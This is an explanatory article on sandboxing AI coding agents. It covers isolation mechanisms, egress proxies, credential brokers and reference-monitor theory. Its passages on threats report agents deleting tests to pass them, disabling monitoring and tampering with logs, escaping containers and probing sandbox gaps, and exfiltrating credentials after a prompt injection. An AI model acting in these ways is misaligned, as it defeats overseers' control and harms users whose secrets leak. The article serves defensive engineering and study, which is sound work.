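# What sandboxes can and cannot guarantee for AI agents: taking back, auditing and stopping their actions

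## What would it mean for an agent's actions to be reclaimable, auditable and interruptible?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools and running code in a loop. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read and edit a software project's files, run its tests and try again when a test fails. Often nobody reads the code before it runs, so developers confine it to a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts what the code can read, change and contact. Sandboxes range from light restrictions on a single process to a separate virtual machine for every job. Sandbox designers want to be able to take back whatever the agent did, examine it, and stop the agent while it is working.

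### The loop, and where the code runs

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness combines the user's request with a description of the available tools and sends the result to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and a single user request can set off hundreds of calls before then.

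The model proposes an action, and the harness executes it and returns the result to the model. The point of execution is the obvious place to check, record or refuse the action. Engineers call forcing every action of a given kind through such a point mediation. But one tool call can start a program that then does many things by itself. If the model proposes running the tests, for example, the test suite may open thousands of files and start other programs without going back to the harness. Only the sandbox limits what those programs can access.

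The harness can share a machine with the code it launches or run on a separate one. OpenAI's developer guide, *Sandbox Agents*, describes sharing as convenient for prototypes. In the separated design, the harness keeps the approvals, the audit log and the recovery state, while the sandbox holds the files and runs the commands with narrow credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that the company first put the log, the harness and the sandbox of its hosted agents into one container, an isolated environment that shares its host's operating system kernel. When a container failed, the session was lost. Code the model wrote also ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection (text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction) only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then adopted a design similar to OpenAI's separated one,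 moving the log and the harness out of the container and putting the credentials where the sandbox cannot reach them. Reclaiming, auditing and interrupting an agent's actions all depend on this separation, because code that runs on the same machine as the log or the stop mechanism may be able to edit the log or kill the stop mechanism.

A sandbox may also cover less than its users assume. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users attach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents, must enforce their own limits.

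### A small job with three needs

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a developer's preprint about an open-source sandbox, describes a typical job for a coding agent: fix a failing test, upgrade a dependency, open a pull request. A dependency is an outside software package that the project relies on. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared code repository, which the project's maintainers can review before merging them.

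Even this harmless-looking job requires network access, credentials and a way to hand back the work. The agent needs the network to download the new version of the package and to reach its model, and data can leave by the same route. It also needs a key for the model and usually a token for GitHub, the service that hosts the repository, and code that can read a token can send it elsewhere. To hand back its work, the agent changes files in the project, possibly including scripts that run automatically on the next upload. Those scripts run on a machine outside the sandbox, so a bad change to one takes effect there.

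*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into tiers that fit this job well. The read-only tier covers browsing the repository, and the next tier covers edits inside the sandbox, such as patching files and running tests. The full-access tier covers network access, credentials, publishing packages and rewriting a project's history, because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. *Code as Agent Harness* would require a human decision before any action in that last tier. An owner could instead withhold the network and the credentials altogether, which would make the agent much safer but leave it unable to open the pull request.

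### The three goals

The definitions depend on a boundary around what the sandbox's owner can restore, observe and stop. A change outside that boundary, such as a sent message or a payment, is an external effect.

An agent's actions are **reclaimable** if the owner can restore the state inside the boundary and take back the resources and permissions the agent received. These are separate abilities, and neither can replace the other. If the upgrade breaks the project, the owner can discard the working copy and return to a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the sandbox's files, memory or both. But if the GitHub token has leaked, restoring a snapshot doesn't help, because the copy of the token outside the sandbox keeps working until somebody revokes it.

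*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a principle of "reversible execution", in which the system saves the state before an action and restores it if a user or a monitor later finds the action harmful, much as a database undoes a faulty transaction. The principle covers only what the system controls, and Fokou concedes that sent emails and calls to outside services may not be reversible. An agent cannot always tell where that control ends. OpenAI's snapshots, for example, skip remote storage that the owner has mounted in the sandbox. Such storage looks like any other folder to the agent, but restoring the snapshot will not undo a deletion there. OpenAI also keeps the harness's state (the conversation, the approvals and the agent's position in the task) separate from the saved files, so returning the files to an earlier point does not by itself return the agent to it.

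An agent's actions are **auditable** if someone can examine an action before it runs and can reconstruct it afterwards from a complete, attributable and tamper-evident record. An audit before the run can prevent harm, but the approver, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, has to predict the proposed command's effects. It is easier to establish what happened after the run, but an audit then is too late to prevent anything and depends wholly on what the system recorded.

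*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about the record. It separates auditability, a property of the system, from auditing, which is reconstructing what happened, and from accountability, the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible. In one of its cases, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it normally or got around the policy. The paper therefore allows three verdicts on any rule: complied, violated, or undecidable from the record. A single missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains. In the pull-request job, a log might show that the agent ran an install command but not which version of the package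 it installed. An auditor could not then tell from the log whether the owner had approved that version.

An agent's actions are **interruptible** if the owner can halt execution at any step, within a known time, without the agent's cooperation, and leave a known state behind. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on agents that work at a command line, contains a specification that meets part of this. Let P be the launched process together with all its descendants, W the workspace, R a set of read-only paths and T a time limit. For every command that passes a preliminary filter, the sandbox guarantees, in slightly simplified notation:

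writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R, net(P) = ∅, time(P) ≤ T

The code writes only to the workspace, reads only the workspace and the permitted paths, has no network access, and either finishes within the time limit or is killed. When time runs out, a watchdog in the parent process kills the whole session. The limit must cover all the code's descendants, meaning every process it starts directly or indirectly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses commonly cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time of the agent's loop, but ending the loop does not necessarily end a background program that an earlier step started.

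The specification provides for stopping the agent at a known time without its cooperation, but it doesn't define the condition of the workspace afterwards. If the watchdog fires halfway through the upgrade, some packages may be new and others old, and the owner needs a snapshot to return to a known state. Interruption therefore relies partly on reclamation. The specification also rules out network access, which avoids a problem in the pull-request job, where stopping the agent after it has uploaded its changes but before it has opened the pull request leaves those changes on GitHub's servers.

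These are working definitions, and other writers divide the subject differently. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field still lacks stable abstractions for authority, trust and privilege. Zhou and colleagues describe even the concept of a harness as "still consolidating". The meaning of "sandbox" also varies, from a restricted process to a legal trial under a regulator's supervision. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines it as a controlled environment for testing AI systems, with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. Monitoring and evidence capture correspond roughly to auditing, and intervention to interruption, but the list has no separate item for restoring an earlier state.

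### Guarantees and tendencies

A guarantee holds whatever the agent tries, provided that its stated assumptions hold. A tendency is what a trained model usually does, such as leaving a project's main branch alone. If GitHub's servers reject every write to the main branch made with the agent's token, that is a guarantee, assuming the servers check tokens correctly and the agent has no other token.

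Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Airlock* that training a model to resist manipulation, or adding a detector for injected instructions, lowers the risk but offers no deterministic guarantee. They therefore design for an agent that may be malicious. Even a defence that usually works may not be enough. Suppose a component correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time, an illustrative figure from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred forbidden requests gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Assuming independence probably makes the component look better than it is, since an attacker who finds a request that works can use it again.

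The model's own assurances count as tendencies. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a runtime defence for agents, gives no security weight to a model's statement that an action is safe or that somebody has approved it. Some engineering measures fall between the two categories. A narrowly limited token restricts what the agent can do, but Anthropic observes that relying on narrow limits assumes something about what the model cannot do with the token, and that this assumption weakens as models improve. Keeping the token out of the sandbox removes the need for that assumption.

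Every guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Ghosh's system, for example, guarantees that a protected credential never enters the virtual machine where the agent works. The machine holds a placeholder, and a proxy on the host swaps in the real value for approved destinations. The trusted base for this guarantee includes the host, the proxy and the software that separates the virtual machine from both, so a flaw in the proxy may break the guarantee. The agent and everything it runs are outside the trusted base, so the guarantee holds even if the agent's code is flawed.

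Designers disagree about what belongs in the base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes the host's operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the component that permits or refuses each action. Abdollahi and colleagues do not trust the host's operating system. They rely on processor hardware and firmware to separate the agent's virtual machine from a second one that enforces the rules and keeps the log. The second machine's kernel and supervising software therefore replace the host's operating system in the base.

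The sharper disagreement is over whether the trusted base includes the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and standing instructions, although it also treats the model as an untrusted generator of code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model and treats it as a potential attacker of the base. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since *SoK* counts the components whose compromise would undermine security, and for many agents in use the model is surely one of them. But if reclaiming, auditing and interrupting are to work whatever the agent tries, the model has to stay outside the base, because protection that depends on the model behaving well is only a tendency, not a guarantee.

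A guarantee also covers only what it states. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service and the misuse of remote services that the policy allows. Ghosh's sandbox controls which hosts the agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them. Verifying the sandbox's record proves that the record is intact, not that the agent did the job well. Both designs would let an agent upload something harmful to GitHub if the policy permitted the upload. The policy may also fail to capture what the user wanted, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves as an open research problem.

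### Mistakes, injections and unauthorised means

The simplest source of trouble is a mistake, such as misreading an error message and deleting the wrong directory, or installing a package whose name resembles the intended one. An agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for a gap in the sandbox, so even a modest boundary catches many mistakes.

Prompt injection adds an adversary. *SoK* gives the example of a project whose introductory file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program. An agent that reads the file to set up the project may obey. According to Jing and colleagues, the failure begins when outside content enters the model's context and then gains authority it should never have had. In the pull-request job, the agent has to read a lot of outside content, including the new package's documentation, the discussion of the bug and the output of other people's code.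 An attacker can also revise the injected text until it works.

A model may also use unauthorised means to complete its task, even without an attacker. An agent asked to make a failing test pass might delete the test, or use a credential it came across to approve its own pull request. More serious cases have occurred. Ghosh notes that OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by a path the network filter did not cover. In such cases the model itself searches for gaps from inside the sandbox, so the search is as capable as the model.

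*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the same security requirements apply whichever of these causes led to a forbidden action. That seems right for enforcement, since a rule can block an upload whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. The cause matters more afterwards. Restoring the files may be enough after a mistake, but after an injection a prudent owner assumes that every credential the agent could reach has leaked, and revokes them all. An agent that works around its limits may also interfere with the records of its actions. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits in which agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

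Any sandbox faces two difficulties. First, generated code is hard to judge before it runs, because a command can look harmless and still start a program whose behaviour the approver cannot foresee. Second, some effects, such as the pull request, reach outside the sandbox, where the owner can no longer count on being able to undo, observe or stop them.

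## How do sandboxes confine an agent, and what does each kind depend on?

The pull-request job begins with a command that installs the new package. Suppose the package's install script does two things nobody wanted: it adds a line to a start-up file in the developer's home directory that will run whenever the developer opens a terminal, and it contacts an unfamiliar server on the internet. The harness handles the install command, but not the file write or the network request that follow.

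For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system instead of relying on checks in the agent's own software. Lists of forbidden commands are an especially weak check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a finding that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of 1,709 such lists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. NVIDIA considers these lists redundant where the operating system enforces proper limits, though possibly useful as a backup.

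To write to a disk or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system that manages the hardware. Every process depends on these calls, whichever program started it, so a check on system calls also covers the install script. Kinds of sandbox differ mainly in what receives the call.

### Restrictions on a process

Linux and macOS both let a program give up access before it starts code it doesn't trust. Every process that the code launches inherits the restrictions.

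On Linux, Landlock restricts access to files. The launcher lists the directories the code may read or write, and the kernel enforces the list from then on. When the install script tries to open the start-up file for writing, the kernel finds no rule that allows it and returns an error. Landlock can also restrict TCP connections, the kind most web traffic uses, but only by port number, so it cannot allow one website and refuse another.

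Seccomp filters system calls. A small program checks each call's number and numeric arguments, then permits or rejects the call. The filter can stop the install script from opening any network connection, but it cannot distinguish between files, because a file's name is stored in the script's memory and the filter receives only the name's address.

Bubblewrap runs the code in Linux namespaces, which give a group of processes their own view of the files, the network and other processes. That view can leave out the home directory or make it read-only. If it has no network interface that leads outside, the script's request fails because it has no route. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each file or network operation against a profile of rules that the launcher supplies.

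These restrictions take effect almost at once because there is no machine to boot. But the code still shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in any part of the kernel that the code can reach may undo the restrictions. Seccomp reduces this risk by blocking system calls that the job doesn't need.

A file write that the sandbox allows can also cause harm later. Coding tools often read configuration files from the project folder, and NVIDIA warns that these files can define commands that run outside the sandbox. It recommends blocking the agent from changing such files anywhere, even if the user approves the change.

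### Containers

A container packages a program with its own set of files and runs it behind several of the same Linux features: namespaces, limits on memory and processor time, and usually a seccomp filter. A program called the container runtime, most commonly runc, sets this up before the code starts.

In a container, the install script's write succeeds, but it changes the container's own copy of the file system. The developer's start-up file stays as it was, and the altered copy disappears when the owner deletes the container. If the owner has shared a folder from the host, however, writes to that folder change the host's files. The script's network request may well succeed too, because Docker, the best-known container tool, gives containers outbound internet access unless the owner changes the settings.

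The owner of a container therefore has to trust the host's kernel, the runtime and the configuration. Configuration is easy to get wrong. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76 per cent of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. It also presents 51 tests that attempt forbidden or risky operations from inside a sandbox, such as changing file permissions or contacting an outside server. An owner can run them to compare what the sandbox permits with what its configuration was meant to permit. On a working installation of Dyff, a framework for assessing AI models, the results mostly matched the configuration, but the tests also revealed exposed environment variables that needed investigation. Programs often keep keys and passwords in such variables.

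A sandbox can also reveal a good deal about its owner even if nothing escapes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one operator was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place, despite initial countermeasures.

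### A second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel between the code and the host. It runs as an ordinary program and implements Linux's system calls itself. When the install script opens a file, gVisor looks for it in the sandbox's own file tree, and a helper process provides access to any host folders that the owner has shared. The network request goes through gVisor's own networking code, which passes packets to the host.

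gVisor may make only a limited set of system calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to exploit a flaw in gVisor and then a second flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach. The drawback is speed. Young and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, compared gVisor with ordinary containers and found system calls 2.2 times slower and file opening 216 times slower. Installing a package can involve opening thousands of small files, so the second figure matters for this job. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles both operations, and current versions probably do better.

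A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep its memory separate from the host's. Amazon built Firecracker to start large numbers of small virtual machines, each with only a few simulated devices. Inside one, the guest kernel turns the install script's write into changes on a virtual disk, and Firecracker stores the changed blocks on the host without having to interpret the file names. The network request leaves through a virtual network card, and the host's firewall determines where it can go.

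With this design, a flaw in the guest kernel alone does not give the agent access to the host. The owner has to trust the processor, the software that simulates the devices, and the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, a part of the host's own kernel. Sharing a folder with the guest adds more code to the trusted computing base, because software on the host must process the guest's file operations.

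Firecracker's developers specify that a minimal virtual machine starts running the guest's programs within 125 milliseconds and has at most 5 MiB of memory overhead. Loading the project and its tools takes extra time. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside small virtual machines, using Firecracker or one of several alternatives. Owners can keep their existing container tools, but each group of containers has to boot its own kernel.

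### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can access only its own block of memory and cannot make system calls. To do anything else, it has to call functions that the host supplies. If the host gives access only to the project folder, the install script can write there but cannot open the developer's start-up file. If the host supplies no networking function, the script cannot make the request either.

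The trusted computing base here consists of the WebAssembly runtime, the functions the host supplies and whatever the runtime itself runs on. This can be a fairly small amount of code, but the program first has to be compiled to WebAssembly. The pull-request job needs a shell, a package manager and the project's own test tools, and many of these don't work in WebAssembly without changes. WebAssembly is better suited to small generated scripts. It also slows some programs down. *Not So Fast* (Jangda et al., 2019) found that a set of standard benchmark programs ran on average 45 per cent slower as WebAssembly in Firefox, and 55 per cent slower in Chrome, than as native code.

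### What the isolation costs

Start-up time matters less if an agent keeps its sandbox for the whole session. *Sandboxed Tools Example (Go)*, from the Agent Sandbox project, creates a sandbox on Kubernetes (software for managing containers across many machines) at the first tool call and reuses it for later ones. The project says this cuts the overhead from several seconds to milliseconds. But later commands can then access whatever earlier ones left behind. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

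| Sandbox | What handles the write and the request | What the owner must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel, with extra rules | The host's kernel and the rules | No boot |
| Container | The host's kernel, with a separate view of files and network | The host's kernel, the runtime and the configuration | Several seconds to create on Kubernetes, milliseconds to reuse |
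| gVisor | gVisor, then a small part of the host's kernel | gVisor and that part of the host's kernel | System calls 2.2 times slower, file opening 216 times slower (2019) |
| Firecracker | The guest kernel, then simulated devices | The processor, KVM and Firecracker | Up to 125 milliseconds to start, up to 5 MiB of memory |
| Kata | The guest kernel, then simulated devices | The processor, the hypervisor, the simulated devices and Kata's own software | One kernel boot for each group of containers |
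| WebAssembly | Functions that the host supplies | The runtime, those functions and the system beneath them | 45 to 55 per cent slower in browsers (2019) |

These figures come from different machines, workloads and years, so the table isn't a ranking. Rashidi finds that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. That survey includes one figure for a whole agent system, IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party components from one another. It added less than 30 per cent to the running time of most tested queries.

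### The proxy and the broker

The install job needs to reach the package's download site but no unfamiliar servers. Most of the sandboxes above allow either full network access or none. An owner who wants something in between needs an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all of the sandbox's network traffic must pass through.

When the install script requests a connection, the proxy compares the destination with a list the owner has approved, then opens or refuses the connection. It can also record the decision. This works only if the sandbox has no other route to the network. Many programs learn about a proxy from an environment variable, which a hostile script can ignore. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scoring scheme that gives such cooperative arrangements 1 out of 4 for strength. Kernel restrictions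 that a process cannot lift score 3. Looking up a host's name also creates network traffic, so NVIDIA recommends limiting those lookups to trusted servers.

A proxy can usually see which host the code is trying to contact, but encryption hides what the code sends. To check the contents, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which makes any secrets in it readable at the proxy. For agents that operate a web browser, Rashidi describes a design called ceLLMate that checks web requests rather than clicks and keystrokes, since any change to a website has to reach its servers as a request. A list of approved hosts is a cruder control, and an approved host may itself accept uploads of stolen data.

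A credential broker keeps secrets outside the sandbox, so code inside it cannot print or copy them. Ghosh's proxy, for example, exchanges a placeholder for the real credential.

The agent can still use the credential through the broker. A broker that adds a GitHub token to every request for GitHub will add it to harmful requests too, so the token needs narrow permissions. Withdrawing permissions early also helps. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that grants time-limited permissions for a subtask and revokes them as soon as the subtask ends.

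### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company combined these parts for three groups of users. In the claude.ai chat service, generated code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, and its files last for one session. The code has no access to the user's computer. The container is meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers' data separate. An unwanted install script could do little there, but Claude can't work on the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

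Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. It originally let the agent read files but asked for permission before any write, shell command or network access. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox, based on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux, that allows reads, restricts writes to the workspace and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84 per cent because most work could proceed within those limits. A process outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without the restrictions.

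Claude Cowork is for office work, and its typical user cannot be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic put it in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. This virtual machine, the guest, has its own Linux kernel and can access only a folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. The user can share files as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Credentials stay in the host operating system's store for secrets (the keychain), and the guest gets a limited token for each session. Two of the design's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would hold even if the agent took full control of the guest.

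At first, Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the restrictions, which was an advantage over Claude Code. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine.

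Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that executed code can reach. That holds for the install script, whose file write and network request meet the same limits as before. But the harness now handles the model's proposals and the output of untrusted commands directly on the user's computer, so a flaw in the harness could expose more than it did inside the virtual machine. Agent Sandbox also keeps the loop outside the sandbox. According to its documentation, the sample server for the loop does not authenticate its clients, and anyone who can reach it can approve their own tool calls, so operators have to restrict access to it themselves.

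Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers to the host. These programs connect Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol. Some need to work with programs on the host, and they had been hard to audit inside the guest. The virtual machine no longer confines them, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. This seems a larger concession than moving the loop, although Anthropic's ordinary desktop application already worked this way.

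### A request from the user

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste instructions into Claude Code. The instructions looked like a routine task but included stealing the user's cloud credentials. In 25 runs with the same instructions, Claude sent the credentials to an outside address 24 times.

The figure applies to one set of instructions, so it doesn't estimate how often such tricks succeed. But it shows a weakness in defences that judge a request by what the user wants. These instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

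A boundary can stop the theft without anyone judging the request. Anthropic names egress controls, which block the upload, and file restrictions, which stop the agent from reading the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default but allows file reads. A user fooled by the pasted instructions might also approve a request for network access, so restricting file access seems safer. NVIDIA recommends a ban on reading outside the workspace but doesn't list it as mandatory. In Cowork, the agent could see the credentials file only if the user had shared the folder containing it.

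### Where isolation has failed

Containers depend on their runtime to confine an agent. Rashidi confirms in the US government's vulnerability database that a 2024 flaw in the runtime runc, since patched, allowed a malicious container to reach the host's file system. The flaw was not specific to agents, but many agent sandboxes use runc.

A container also depends on the host's kernel, although configuration mistakes are easier to exploit. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), on a benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI, reports that AI agents escaped from containers with known misconfigurations but solved none of the kernel-level scenarios under the tested conditions. These results date from March 2026, and performance rose when the models had larger token budgets, so the kernel result may not last. AISI ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so that an agent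 that escaped the container would still be isolated from real infrastructure.

Timing can also defeat a sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. A project's settings could take effect while the program was starting up. The fix was to wait for the user's consent before processing those settings. Rashidi finds two flaws of this kind in the vulnerability database, with severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10.

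Anthropic concludes from its experience that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. The hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor proved dependable in its products, but its custom egress proxy let data leave through an approved domain. One company's record is limited evidence, and the runc flaw shows that widely used components can fail too. There is still good reason to expect the pattern, because skilled attackers have been testing seccomp and gVisor for years, whereas a new proxy has had little outside scrutiny. The proxy's job is also harder to specify, since it has to capture what the owner means to allow, while a hypervisor has to keep one machine's memory separate from another's.

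Harnesses are also fairly new software, and outsiders have found flaws in them. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest for finding security vulnerabilities, had a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded entries that only manipulated the model or that needed an unsafe mode, so each successful entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use.

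### What a proof covers

Testing can find flaws in a kernel but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification aims to show this with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. The best-known case is seL4, a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, wrote a precise specification of how the kernel should respond to every call, and then proved that the code cannot behave in any other way. If B stands for the set of possible behaviours, the result is:

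B(code) ⊆ B(specification)

The specification rules out crashes and many of the memory errors that attackers exploit, so the code cannot have them either. Later proofs showed that seL4, given suitable access rights, can keep compartments from reading or changing one another's data. If the agent's virtual machine ran in one compartment and the egress proxy in another, the install script could take over its whole compartment and still be unable to alter the proxy's memory.

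The 2009 proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof about reading data does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The guarantees also depend on somebody setting the access rights correctly.

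Nobody has verified the whole of Linux, which is far larger than seL4. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li and colleagues (2021) reorganised KVM so that a small core controls access to each virtual machine's memory. They could then verify the core alone, proving that it protects the confidentiality and integrity of the machines' data even if the rest of the hypervisor is compromised. Their proof also assumes correct hardware.

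A verified hypervisor would make the separation between an agent and its host much more trustworthy, but the proof doesn't cover the proxy, the broker or the owner's policy. If the policy had allowed the upload in Anthropic's February exercise, even a perfect hypervisor would have transmitted the stolen credentials. Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and none deals with mistakes in the policy.

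### Whether the agent uses a gap

A gap in the sandbox does less harm if the agent leaves it alone. In November 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation called Siren, which tested its recent models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the models looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but in about 2 per cent or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

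Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the recent models misused what they found only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of the time, against 25.8 per cent for the older Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic combined the instructions with a tool for reporting flaws and a filter on commands, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. Two models also completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that could be done without leaving the sandbox.

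These rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes that the models often suspected a test, and that Anthropic had tuned the command filter on the same scenarios, so the filter may do worse on new ones. Anthropic also cautions that the measures don't replace fixing the sandbox. The install script, for example, is ordinary code, so instructions to the model don't affect it once it is running, and it can use any gap the owner has left open.

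## What can a monitor that watches execution guarantee in principle?

Kernel checks, egress proxies and credential brokers sit between running code and the resources it requests, and decide whether to allow each request as it arrives. Some of their failures come from poor construction, as with the custom proxy that let data out through an approved domain. But even a perfectly built component would have limits, because it has only the information available while the program is still running. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits between 1972 and 2005 for programs in general, so they also apply to an agent's install script.

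### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's plan for this. The panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine and could run any code on it, which is close to the position of a sandboxed agent.

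The plan relied on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch off the protection. The system must invoke it on every access, because any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

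GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed this test. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran without that check. The supervisor couldn't be counted as part of the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. The verified kernel seL4 comes much closer to passing the test. Teams of testers had also broken into GCOS III, but Anderson put limited trust in such exercises because they can prove that a flaw exists but not that a system is secure.

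By this standard, a harness that approves tool calls is not a reference monitor for files or the network, because the install script's later actions never pass through it. An egress proxy can be a reference monitor for network traffic, but only if the sandbox has no other route out. A language model that approves actions fails the size requirement, however accurate it is, because nobody can yet analyse one completely.

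### What halting can enforce

Suppose a monitor meets all three requirements and can only observe a program's steps and halt the program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies such a monitor could enforce. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems are monitors of this kind. They have no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different input.

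Let σ be an execution, meaning a finite or endless sequence of steps, and let P(σ) mean that the policy permits σ. The policy is a safety property if, for every σ:

¬P(σ) ⇒ σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that ¬P(σ′τ) for every continuation τ

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only observe and halt a program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is one that every forbidden run violates at some definite point, after which nothing can make the run acceptable. "The code never writes outside the workspace" is a safety property, because no later step can change the fact that a forbidden write took place.

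In the proof, the monitor observes only one run, so the policy must permit or forbid each run independently of the others. The monitor can only stop a forbidden run after finitely many steps, so some finite prefix σ′ of that run must already be forbidden. The program might stop at the end of σ′, so the monitor has to halt it before σ′ is complete. This also blocks every continuation of σ′. If the policy permitted one of them, the monitor would be blocking a permitted run. A policy that the monitor enforces exactly must therefore forbid every continuation of σ′, which is the defining condition of a safety policy.

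Two halting monitors that run side by side enforce both of their safety properties, so an owner can write a file rule and a network rule separately. Making a monitor stricter never causes a violation of a safety property, although the strictest possible monitor is useless because it permits nothing.

### A monitor with two states

Schneider's own example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. An agent's owner might want a similar rule, that the code sends nothing to the network once it has read a secret. The monitor only has to remember whether the code has read a secret yet, so it needs two states:

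| State | Code reads a secret | Code sends to the network | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Halt | Allow |

The monitor starts in Clean and never returns to it. Suppose the sandbox for the pull-request job contains a file with a GitHub token, and the monitor treats that file as a secret. Some possible runs are:

| Run | What the monitor does | Would the token have left? |
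|---|---|---|
| Download the package, run the tests | Allows it | No |
| Download the package, read the token, edit a file | Allows it | No |
| Read the token, upload it | Halts the code before the upload | Yes |
| Read the token, run the tests, download another package | Halts the code before the download | No |
| Read the token, copy it into a project file, finish | Allows it | Not during this run |

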